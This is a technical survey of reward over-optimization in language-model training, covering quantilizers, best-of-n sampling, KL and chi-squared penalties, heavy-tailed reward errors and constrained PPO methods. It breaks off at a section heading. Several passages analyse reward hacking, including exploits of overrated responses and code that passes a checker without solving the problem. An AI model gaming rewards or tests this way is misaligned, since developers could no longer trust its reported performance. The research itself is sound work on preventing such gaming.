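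Repetition is a more serious problem. Suppose a system makes ten decisions, and the reference has a 10% chance of taking the highest-scoring option at each one. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes that option every time. If harm follows only when the system takes it all ten times, the reference causes harm in one of every ten billion runs on average, and the quantilizer causes it in every run. The factor of 10 for each decision compounds to $10^{10}$ over the sequence.

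Quantilizing over complete ten-step plans would restore the factor of 10, but it would require sampling and scoring whole plans. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions in environments with finitely many states and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. It assumes that costs are independent, which is not true in the ten-decision example.

Quantilizers answer an old objection to satisficing, the strategy of accepting anything that is good enough. A satisficer's modest goal does not stop it from building a maximizer, since a maximizer would certainly produce a good enough result. A quantilizer stays close to its base distribution, so, as MIRI points out, it is unlikely to do this if delegating to a maximizer is a bizarre action under that distribution.

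Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top 10%, because the proxy is probably least reliable at the very top. The hidden-cost bound is the same, since the band also holds 10% of the reference's probability. The measured reward is lower, so this helps only if the errors are concentrated in the top 5%. One person who replied doubted that they would be.

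### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models often use a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, in which they draw $n$ responses from the reference and return the one with the highest score. A response can be returned only if it is among the $n$ draws, so the probability of returning it is at most $n$ times its probability under the reference. Taylor's bound therefore also holds for best-of-n, with $n$ in place of $1/q$.

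| Policy in the four-response example | Probabilities | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.2$ | 0 / 0 / 0.75 / 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.61 | 5.0 |
| Tilt with the same reward | 0.05 / 0.14 / 0.32 / 0.49 | 2.25 | 1.14 | 9.8 |
| Best of 5 | 0.03 / 0.30 / 0.45 / 0.23 | 1.87 | 0.74 | 4.5 |

To find the KL divergence of best-of-n, suppose that there are no ties and that each single response is very unlikely. The percentile rank $u$ of a random reference response is then uniform between 0 and 1, and the rank of the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is

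$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 100$ this is 3.62 nats, compared with 4.61 for a quantilizer that uses the top 1%.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If the reference has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. They also show that if no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n = 100$ and $\delta$ of one in a million, that is about 0.02 nats. The formula is therefore accurate enough for long texts, but it overstates how far best-of-n is from the reference when answers are short.

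Mroueh derives bounds for other divergences. The forward KL of best-of-n can be as large as $n - 1 - \log n$, which is 6.7 nats at $n = 10$, compared with 1.4 for reverse KL. Forward KL is larger because best-of-n almost never returns the responses that the reward model ranks lowest.

### When best-of-n matches the tilt

The density $n u^{n-1}$ equals $n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$, which is an exponential tilt where the reward is the logarithm of the response's rank and $\beta$ is $1/(n-1)$. So when there are many responses, each of them unlikely, and no ties, best-of-n is exactly the closest policy to the reference for a given average log rank. Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, likewise find that best-of-n is essentially the policy that RLHF would learn from a transformed reward.

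For the original scores, best-of-n usually doesn't match a tilted policy exactly. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that the two coincide for single outputs only if the scores have one particular distribution, with a fixed maximum and an exponential tail below it. In the four-response example, a tilt with the same divergence as best-of-5 scores 1.95, compared with 1.87 for best-of-5.

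Yang and colleagues show that best-of-n with $n = e^K$ samples approaches the optimal policy for a KL budget of $K$ nats as outputs get longer, assuming that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones, and show that the per-token divergence between the two policies goes to zero.

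These results explain why best-of-n does so well in practice, but using it in place of training can take a lot of compute because the budget $K$ grows with the length of the text. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token text has a budget of 20 nats, which would take about 485 million samples. Mroueh bounds the divergence between the two policies for finite $n$, but the bound can be extremely loose. For best-of-5 and a budget of $\log 5$ nats in the four-response example, the bound is more than 1,000 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.41.

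Developers who want the exponential tilt itself can use soft best-of-n, which draws $n$ responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Its output distribution approaches the tilt as $n$ grows, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the remaining gap. According to *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026), the distribution at any finite $n$ is closer to the reference than the full tilt is, so the error from drawing too few samples is toward imitation.

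### More samples without more pressure

In ordinary best-of-n, $n$ sets both the amount of computation and how strongly outputs are optimized against the reward model. If the fourth response is the harmful one, best-of-5 returns it 23% of the time and best-of-50 returns it 92% of the time, so a developer with more computing power gets a worse policy. Measurements on real reward models also show that the true reward eventually falls as $n$ grows.

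Sriraman and Block (2026) separate the two settings in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Their method draws $N$ responses and returns a random one from the top $N/M$. As $N$ grows, its output distribution approaches the reference distribution conditioned on its top $1/M$, which is a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$. With $M = 5$, the probability of the harmful response stays near 25% however many samples the developer draws.

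Sriraman and Block derive this policy from a penalty. They maximize the proxy reward minus a large multiple of a divergence that counts only probability ratios above $M$, and prove that the conditioned reference is the solution. So a weighted sum can also produce the quantilizer, provided the sum penalizes large ratios instead of KL.

Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the probability that a response beats a random one from the reference. By the proxy's ranking, the top-fifth policy wins 90% of the time and best-of-5 wins at most 83%. By the true ranking, the loss compared with a good policy grows with $M$ times the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. It does not grow with $N$. Ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ has nearly the same guarantee, and they expect it to stay dominant wherever developers can tune $n$.

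The guarantee requires an accurate reward model. InstructGPT's reward models disagreed with new labelers about 30% of the time, and with an error rate near that, the bound is useless by $M = 4$. Training a network to behave like a quantilizer, instead of sampling and filtering each time, is an open problem, according to a contributor to the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization.

### Aspirations and satisfactory levels

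Jobst Heitzig and co-authors go further and remove the maximized quantity. Their aspiration-based agents receive a target range for the expected total of some measure. The agent plans to keep the expected total within that range, adjusting the target for each later step. If the environment is known and the target is feasible, this method guarantees that the expected total lands in the range. Usually many policies qualify, so the designer can add safety criteria to choose among them.

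That freedom is also the weak point, because a policy can meet the target and still be far from the reference. With a target of 2 in the four-response example, an agent could always give the third response, or give the fourth two-thirds of the time and the first otherwise. These policies are 1.90 and 1.59 nats from the reference, while the closest policy that averages 2 is 0.80 nats away. Even when the target is modest, an agent trying to be certain of reaching it may remove anything that could interfere. The design's safety therefore depends on how it chooses among the qualifying policies, and closeness to a trusted reference is one possible criterion.

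*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models without retraining them. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, minus a KL penalty, subject to minimum levels for the other rewards. At each token, it estimates the Lagrange multipliers for these minimums and uses them to reweight the model's probabilities.

The case for minimum levels rests on a small experiment. The researchers sampled responses from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so they argue that there is little reason to push the score much higher. When GPT-4 judged helpfulness, SITAlign with a floor on harmlessness beat a reward-weighting method by 22.3 percentage points, counting ties. The margin was about 10 points with a floor on humor.

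The experiment supports a floor on each response, but SITAlign constrains expected scores, so harmless responses can still offset harmful ones. To save time, SITAlign finds its multipliers with a quadratic approximation around zero. For a floor of 1.763 in the four-response example, the same approximation gives $\lambda = 1.29$ instead of 1, and the policy averages 2.05. That error is on the safe side, but it means the model's average may differ from the floor a developer sets.

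## Language models trained for reward under a KL limit

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, but developers more often train the model to score higher under a KL limit. Finding out when this training stops helping requires measuring the true reward, and human ratings cost too much to collect at every stage.

### Gold and proxy reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the cost of human raters by using a large reward model instead. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a chatbot against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

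Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two simple formulas fit the gold reward, measured from its starting value:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is not the KL weight. A larger $\alpha$ makes the initial gain faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes the decline start earlier. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, reinforcement learning reaches its highest gold reward, 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and the gain is back to zero by 55 nats.

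The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats of KL divergence), and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the chatbot could optimize against them for longer. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, since proxies trained on fewer were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped a lot, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

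Optimizing a score unavoidably makes it a somewhat worse measure. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Half of every gain in proxy reward is then noise, but the other half is real, so the gold reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall in gold reward they observed must have another cause, most likely responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

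The researchers left the KL penalty out of nearly all their reinforcement learning runs. When they added it, the chatbot reached a higher proxy reward at any given divergence, as the exact theory predicts. Surprisingly, the gold reward at that divergence was no higher. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which stopping early would also have done. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

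One argument for the KL-budget form is that it gets the most reward possible within a given KL distance. These experiments weaken that argument, because the extra proxy reward brought no real benefit.

KL divergence was also a poor way to compare training methods. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a limit that suits best-of-n would stop reinforcement learning too early. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked higher. This result somewhat supports stopping at a given level of proxy reward, as Moskovitz and colleagues propose.

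### What later measurements added

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

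The proof treats the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. The first limit, $K$, is again the square-root law. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among those $2M$, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

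So the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. If the number of comparisons doubles, the budget should rise by at most 0.69 nats. If every response is relevant ($p = 1$), 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 13 nats, and the largest possible gain is only 10% higher than with 30,000 comparisons.

Real reward models also learn about responses outside their training data, so the assumption of independence is strong. But in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It gives a practical rule for choosing $K$, though the rule allows a wide range of values because $p$ is unknown. With $p = 0.01$, the same 300,000 comparisons support less than 9 nats. The theory explains why the gain levels off but not why it reverses.

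Direct preference methods such as DPO over-optimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not stop the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same rise and fall as typical of real training runs.

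Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for $k$ such rounds, each covering a distance $d/k$:

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Each round increases the gold reward by as much as a fresh run over a short distance would, so the highest achievable gold reward is $k$ times as large. This is surely too optimistic for large $k$. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the researchers did not test it. But it suggests that new data can correct the reward where the policy has moved, which a tighter KL limit cannot do.

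### Unbounded reward for almost no divergence

A KL limit restricts how much more often the policy can give an unusual response, but not how much the reward model overrates it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can make the limit useless. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

The argument depends on the tail of the reward distribution, or how quickly very high scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-st}$ with $s > 0$. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as normal distributions are.

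Suppose that, for ever larger values of $t$, the reference policy has probability $1/t^2$ of giving a response that the reward model overrates by $t$ points. These responses are only average in true quality. If the trained policy gives such a response with probability $c/t$ and keeps all other responses in the same proportions to one another, the proxy reward rises by about $c$ points.

| Overrating, $t$ | Probability under the reference | Probability after training | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) | Gain in true reward |
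|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 10 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 10 | 0.0013 | 0 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in a million | 10 | 0.000017 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a quintillion | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.000027 | 0 |

The divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the old probability. As $t$ increases, the new probability shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the reward is heavy-tailed, for any average reward and any positive divergence, some policy exceeds that reward while staying within that divergence. The exponential tilt does not exist in this case, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

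Making closeness to the reference the objective does not solve the problem, because a policy can meet any floor on the average reward by copying the reference and very rarely giving an enormously overrated response. Such a policy is nearly harmless but useless. Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a related objective, in which the benefit of a higher average reward levels off. A floor on every response can also fail. If the error in the measured reward is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, responses above a very high threshold are no better on average than the reference's.

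With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small gain in proxy reward. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded above, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to real reward models. They scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 points and would diverge from the chatbot by 13.35 nats, because the chatbot would almost never write that sequence by itself. The KL limit works well against this kind of error.

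So heavy tails probably did not cause the declines in the gold-model experiments. Light tails guarantee improvement only if the error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate this condition. Their result is more of a warning about future rewards, such as sales or clicks, where extreme values are common.

### The case for chi-squared divergence

A different measure of closeness can make rare, overrated responses more expensive. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, and subtracts one:

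$$\chi^2(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1.$$

The first three policies in the heavy-tail table each have a chi-squared divergence of about 100, and the last has one of about a million. The divergence grows with the square of the gain instead of vanishing. This protection requires the error to have finite variance. If overrating by $t$ points had a probability of $t^{-1.5}$, chi-squared divergence would also shrink to zero as $t$ increased.

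Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee. They assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation $\rho$ under the reference policy, and that the trained policy does nothing the reference never does. Let $\Delta$ be a gain over the reference and $\sigma$ a standard deviation under it. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

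If both rewards are scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the proxy is $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an error uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of this error by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting the error's largest possible contribution from the proxy gain leaves the minimum that must come from the true reward.

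The bound suggests penalizing the square root of the chi-squared divergence with a weight of $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Even a good proxy needs a substantial penalty, since at a correlation of 0.9 the weight is still 44% of what it would be with almost no correlation. The developer also has to estimate $\rho$, which takes some measurements of the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

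The best policy under a chi-squared penalty is no longer an exponential tilt. If the objective is $R - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, the probability ratio is a straight line in the reward, cut off at zero:

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - c}{\beta}\right),$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take the four-response example in which the last response has a false score of 10 and a true value of 0. The proxy and true rewards then have a correlation of just 0.15. The table compares two policies with the same proxy reward.

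| Policy | Probabilities of the four responses | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 / 0.300 / 0.150 / 0.050 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.320 / 0.240 / 0.149 / 0.291 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| Chi-squared, $\beta = 2$ | 0.225 / 0.285 / 0.218 / 0.273 | 3.45 | 0.72 |

Both policies give the bad response far too often, but the chi-squared policy also gives the good third response more often, and the tilt does not. As long as no response reaches zero probability, the gain in true reward under the chi-squared penalty is the covariance of the two rewards divided by $\beta$, so the gain is positive whenever the rewards are positively correlated. Here the first response reaches zero probability once $\beta$ falls to 1.1. With a much weaker penalty, the policy shifts to the fourth response and the true reward falls to zero, so chi-squared regularization also needs a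 well-chosen $\beta$.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrive at chi-squared divergence by considering the problem of limited data. In one of their examples, the data consists of 1,000 comparisons, and the reference model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being given as a response. All other answers are worth 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case the reward model has no information about which one is good.

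If it guesses wrong, a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ leads to a policy that gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time and earns 0.02, while the reference policy earns 0.25. Huang, Zhan and colleagues propose adding chi-squared to the KL penalty. At the same $\beta$, the resulting policy gives that answer about 0.5% of the time and earns 0.497. With KL alone, a policy would have earned 0.47 at a well-chosen weight of about 0.14. The main advantage of chi-squared in this example is therefore that the weight matters less, although the researchers also construct a harder case in which no KL weight works well.

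χPO changes one line of DPO by adding the probability ratio to its logarithm. It provably does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The proof assumes that preferences follow the standard formula, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that the rewards implied by the policies are bounded. The bound on the shortfall grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so it is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting results.

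χPO was tested on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline, and the table gives the percentage that won.

| KL or mixed weight | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

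At its best setting, DPO did about as well as χPO, with a 0.7-point difference that is within the noise. With weak regularization or long training, DPO's performance collapsed, while χPO's mostly did not. Some of that gap arose because the same regularization weight kept χPO closer to the reference model. Still, a method that degrades less at poor settings is valuable when the developer can't measure the true reward and so can't find the best setting.

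Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in five environments, using the weight for each that gave the highest true reward. In the language task, where a larger reward model provided the true reward, training scored 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs, which was 0.27.

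In the other environments, what the penalty compared often mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared. A penalty can apply to the policy's actions in each situation or to its occupancy measure, the distribution of situations it encounters and actions it takes. The two can differ because small changes in actions can add up, as when small changes in insulin doses lead to dangerous glucose levels. In the glucose simulation, penalties on actions did no better than the starting policy, which scored −72.6 (in thousands), while penalties on occupancy reached −47.6 with chi-squared and −48.9 with KL. In a simulated pandemic, KL did slightly better than chi-squared. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, since it faces only one situation per prompt, but they differ for agents that act over many steps.

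### What a KL limit still offers

The heavy-tail argument applies only when rewards have no practical upper limit, and a developer can impose one. If no response can score more than 10 points above average, the first policy in the heavy-tail table gains 0.1 points instead of 10. Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward. The cap has to apply to each response, because a cap on the average would still allow rare extreme scores.

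A KL limit also bounds how much true reward can be lost, whatever the proxy's errors. If true quality lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average quality of a policy within $K$ nats of the reference is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ below the reference's. A limit of 0.02 nats therefore caps the loss at 0.1. At 2 nats or more, the bound allows a complete loss, and language models usually move further than that over a whole response. At the distances developers use, a KL limit therefore serves mainly as a way to stop training early.

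If the developer knows when to stop, stopping early is useful enough to justify the KL penalty. Periodic human ratings can show where quality peaks, and the fitted curves help to predict the peak from runs that use less compute.

Developers can also score each response with several reward models and use the lowest score. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scores among the known remedies for over-optimization. If a second model scored the fourth response 0 instead of 10, taking the lower score would remove the error. But models trained on the same comparisons share many of their mistakes, and if both scored the response 10, the error would remain.

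A more ambitious remedy is to fix the reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a faulty hand-written reward. They collect preferences between this policy's behavior and the reference policy's, and use them to learn a correction to the reward. The correction mainly lowers scores that were too high. They then repeat the process with the corrected reward.

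They tested the repair method in four of the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues used, and it beat training on the faulty reward with the best of the divergence penalties. It also produced better policies than the reference in all four. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the repair method received new preferences, which the researchers simulated from the true reward. The repaired reward is also still a proxy, and in the glucose task, much longer training on it eventually made the policy worse again. Still, the experiments suggest that extra feedback helps more than a better penalty.

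### Checkable rewards and moving references

Many recipes with checkable rewards, including Lambert's examples of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the KL penalty. With a fixed reference, the penalty limits improvement on hard problems. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With $\beta = 0.2$, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^5$, or about 148, but still solves the problem only 13% of the time. Using this policy as the new reference and repeating the step raises the success rate to 96%.

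Resetting the reference in this way is a compromise between penalizing distance from a fixed reference and having no penalty. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list DeepSeek's 2024 and 2025 training procedures and the 2025 method ProRL among the methods that combine a KL penalty with periodic resets. ProRL's developers reported that a penalty toward a fixed reference can come to dominate training and slow the policy's progress.

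Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 have no explicit KL penalty, but their training objective fits the logarithm of the probability ratio between the new policy and the latest one to the reward, which keeps each update close to the latest policy. A recipe without a penalty toward the original model may therefore still limit each step. Two other 2025 methods, A\*-PO and SPO, keep a fixed reference instead.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for resets that applies even when the reward is accurate. Ordinary policy-gradient training changes a response's probability in proportion to how often the policy already gives it. A common, fairly good response can therefore crowd out a rarer, better one. Suppose the policy gives an answer with reward 0.9 half the time and the best answer, with reward 1, one time in six. The remaining probability is spread over many answers with reward 0. The first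 gradient step raises the average reward but slightly lowers the probability of the best answer.

They prove that this can get much worse. In a problem they constructed, the probability of the best response starts at one in six or higher, then becomes exponentially small while the average reward keeps rising. Training then stalls for an exponentially long time. A KL penalty toward the original model does not prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best response has almost vanished.

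With resets, the penalty can be strong, which makes each round easy to solve, and the small improvements add up over the rounds. If the starting probability is one in six, rewards are between 0 and 1, and $\beta = 1$, the average reward comes within 0.01 of the maximum after about 250 rounds, provided that training solves each round accurately enough. The full convergence proofs cover simplified versions of the algorithms and a model that learns only a linear function of fixed features. They show that resets can avoid a real failure, but they don't show how often large language models would fail this way.

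The theory measures success by the same reward that the policy optimizes, so it does not cover cases where that reward is wrong. In those cases, resets remove much of the protection that a fixed reference provides. In the earlier example with a false score of 10, a policy trained with a fixed reference and a strong penalty of $\beta = 10$ gives the bad response 12% of the time and gets a true reward of 0.61, slightly above the reference's. Ten exact rounds with resets are equivalent to a single tilt with $\beta = 1$, which produces that response 99.8% of the time and a true reward near zero.

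There is strong evidence against removing the KL penalty without another safeguard when the reward is learned. In the gold-model experiments, most reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, and their gold reward rose and then fell. Laidlaw and colleagues trained five policies without a penalty, and all five ended up worse than the policies they started from.

A program that checks answers leaves less room for error, but it can still accept a bad answer, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If a correct solution and such an exploit both score 1, an exact tilt and exact resets both preserve the odds between them under the reference. If the reference solves a problem half the time and exploits the checker once in 1,000 attempts, exploits make up about 0.2% of accepted answers. On a hard problem, where the reference produces the solution and the exploit equally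 rarely, half of the accepted answers are exploits.

Ordinary gradient training without a reference model does not preserve the odds between honest solutions and exploits. It most strongly reinforces whichever accepted answer is already more common, so if exploits are slightly ahead, their lead grows. A fixed KL penalty reduces reward the most on hard problems, but the reference's small preference for honest solutions is also easiest to lose on those problems.

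## Models trained for closeness under reward targets

Closeness is the natural objective when a developer knows what average the outputs should have. Suppose a pretrained language model writes short biographies, 10% of them about women, and the developer wants half to be about women. Going past half would be as wrong as falling short, so there is nothing to maximize. The developer wants the model that meets the target while staying as close as possible to the pretrained one.

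### Stated averages for text

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman took this approach in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020). The developer chooses some features of a text and a target average for each, and the method looks for the model with those averages that is closest to the pretrained one. By Csiszár's result, the solution is the pretrained model's probability for each text multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of the text's features.

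In the biography example, the weight is log 9, or 2.20. Each biography of a woman becomes 5 times as likely and every other biography 0.56 times as likely, and the divergence is 0.51 nats. The proportions within each group stay the same, so the model writes about women as it did before, only more often. If the target is 100%, the solution is the pretrained model conditioned on the feature, which is also the solution when a floor applies to every output.

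This formula only defines a target distribution, and a network that generates one token at a time still has to learn it. Generative distributional control, the method that Korbak and colleagues compared with RLHF, trains the network by minimizing forward KL, which discourages collapse onto a few outputs.

A reward is harder to handle this way, because nobody knows in advance what average it should have.

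### Measuring the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues measured the right averages in a small experiment where quality was easy to check. They trained GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a collection of transcribed conversations. The model reads part of a conversation and writes the next reply, which earns two rewards. One is METEOR, a score for how well the reply matches the words, synonyms and phrasing of the reply in the transcript. The other is an intent reward, which is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as giving information or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

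They averaged six automatic measures to stand in for true quality, three for overlap with the transcript and three for the variety and length of the text. They chose measures that first rise and then fall as each reward increases, and did not try to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore compare ways of preventing over-optimization, but it can't show how common it is.

To find the proxy points, they trained GPT-2 on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded both rewards and the quality score during training. They then fitted a surface that predicts quality from the two rewards and took its highest point, at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. This point differed from the peaks for each reward separately. The two rewards are correlated, so the best level of one depends on the level of the other. In a later test, the joint targets led to better quality than the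 separate ones.

The initial runs included 20 quality checks each. With only 5 checks per run, the highest point stayed in the same region of the surface, which matters to anyone who would have to pay human raters for each check.

### Rewards as floors, ceilings and exact targets

Moskovitz and colleagues then compared several ways to use the proxy points. All of them build on PPO.

| Method | Objective | Constraints | Final quality |
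|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without KL | maximize the weighted rewards | none | used only to find the proxy points |
| PPO | maximize the weighted rewards | ceiling on KL | below μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| PPO-SAT | minimize the weighted squared distance from the reward targets | none | below μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| All-PPO | maximize the weighted rewards | ceilings on KL and on each reward | below μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
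| μ-PPO | minimize KL | floor on each reward | second |
| ξ-PPO | minimize KL | each reward equal to its target | highest, by a small margin |

The quality scores appear only as curves, averaged over five runs, with no table of final values. Their scale runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the differences between methods are modest. The two methods that minimize KL ended with higher scores than the other three.

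The reward-floor method, μ-PPO, kept raising the intent score past 0.48, which may be why it finished slightly behind ξ-PPO. The four-response example shows how this can happen if we add a second reward that is 1 for the third and fourth responses and 0 for the others, and set targets of 1.763 for the original reward and 0.5 for the new one.

| Constraints | Probabilities of the four responses | Original reward | New reward | KL (nats) |
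|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floors | 0.146 / 0.238 / 0.323 / 0.293 | 1.763 | 0.616 | 0.531 |
| Exact targets | 0.092 / 0.408 / 0.145 / 0.355 | 1.763 | 0.500 | 0.661 |

Scores on the two rewards tend to rise together, so a policy that reaches the floor on the first reward exceeds the floor on the second. The multiplier on the second floor is then zero, so the constraint does not lower the second reward. With exact targets instead of floors, that multiplier can be negative, and here it is −2.34.

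This correction moves the policy 0.13 nats further from the reference and raises the probability of the fourth response from 29% to 36%. It is worthwhile only if the new reward becomes misleading above 0.5. Otherwise, the floors give a policy that is closer to the reference and no worse on either reward.

All-PPO also stops the rewards from overshooting, but its objective pushes them up while its constraints push them down. In the example runs, its multipliers and rewards swung more than those of the other methods, and the researchers think this instability hurt its quality.

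### What the comparison can and can't settle

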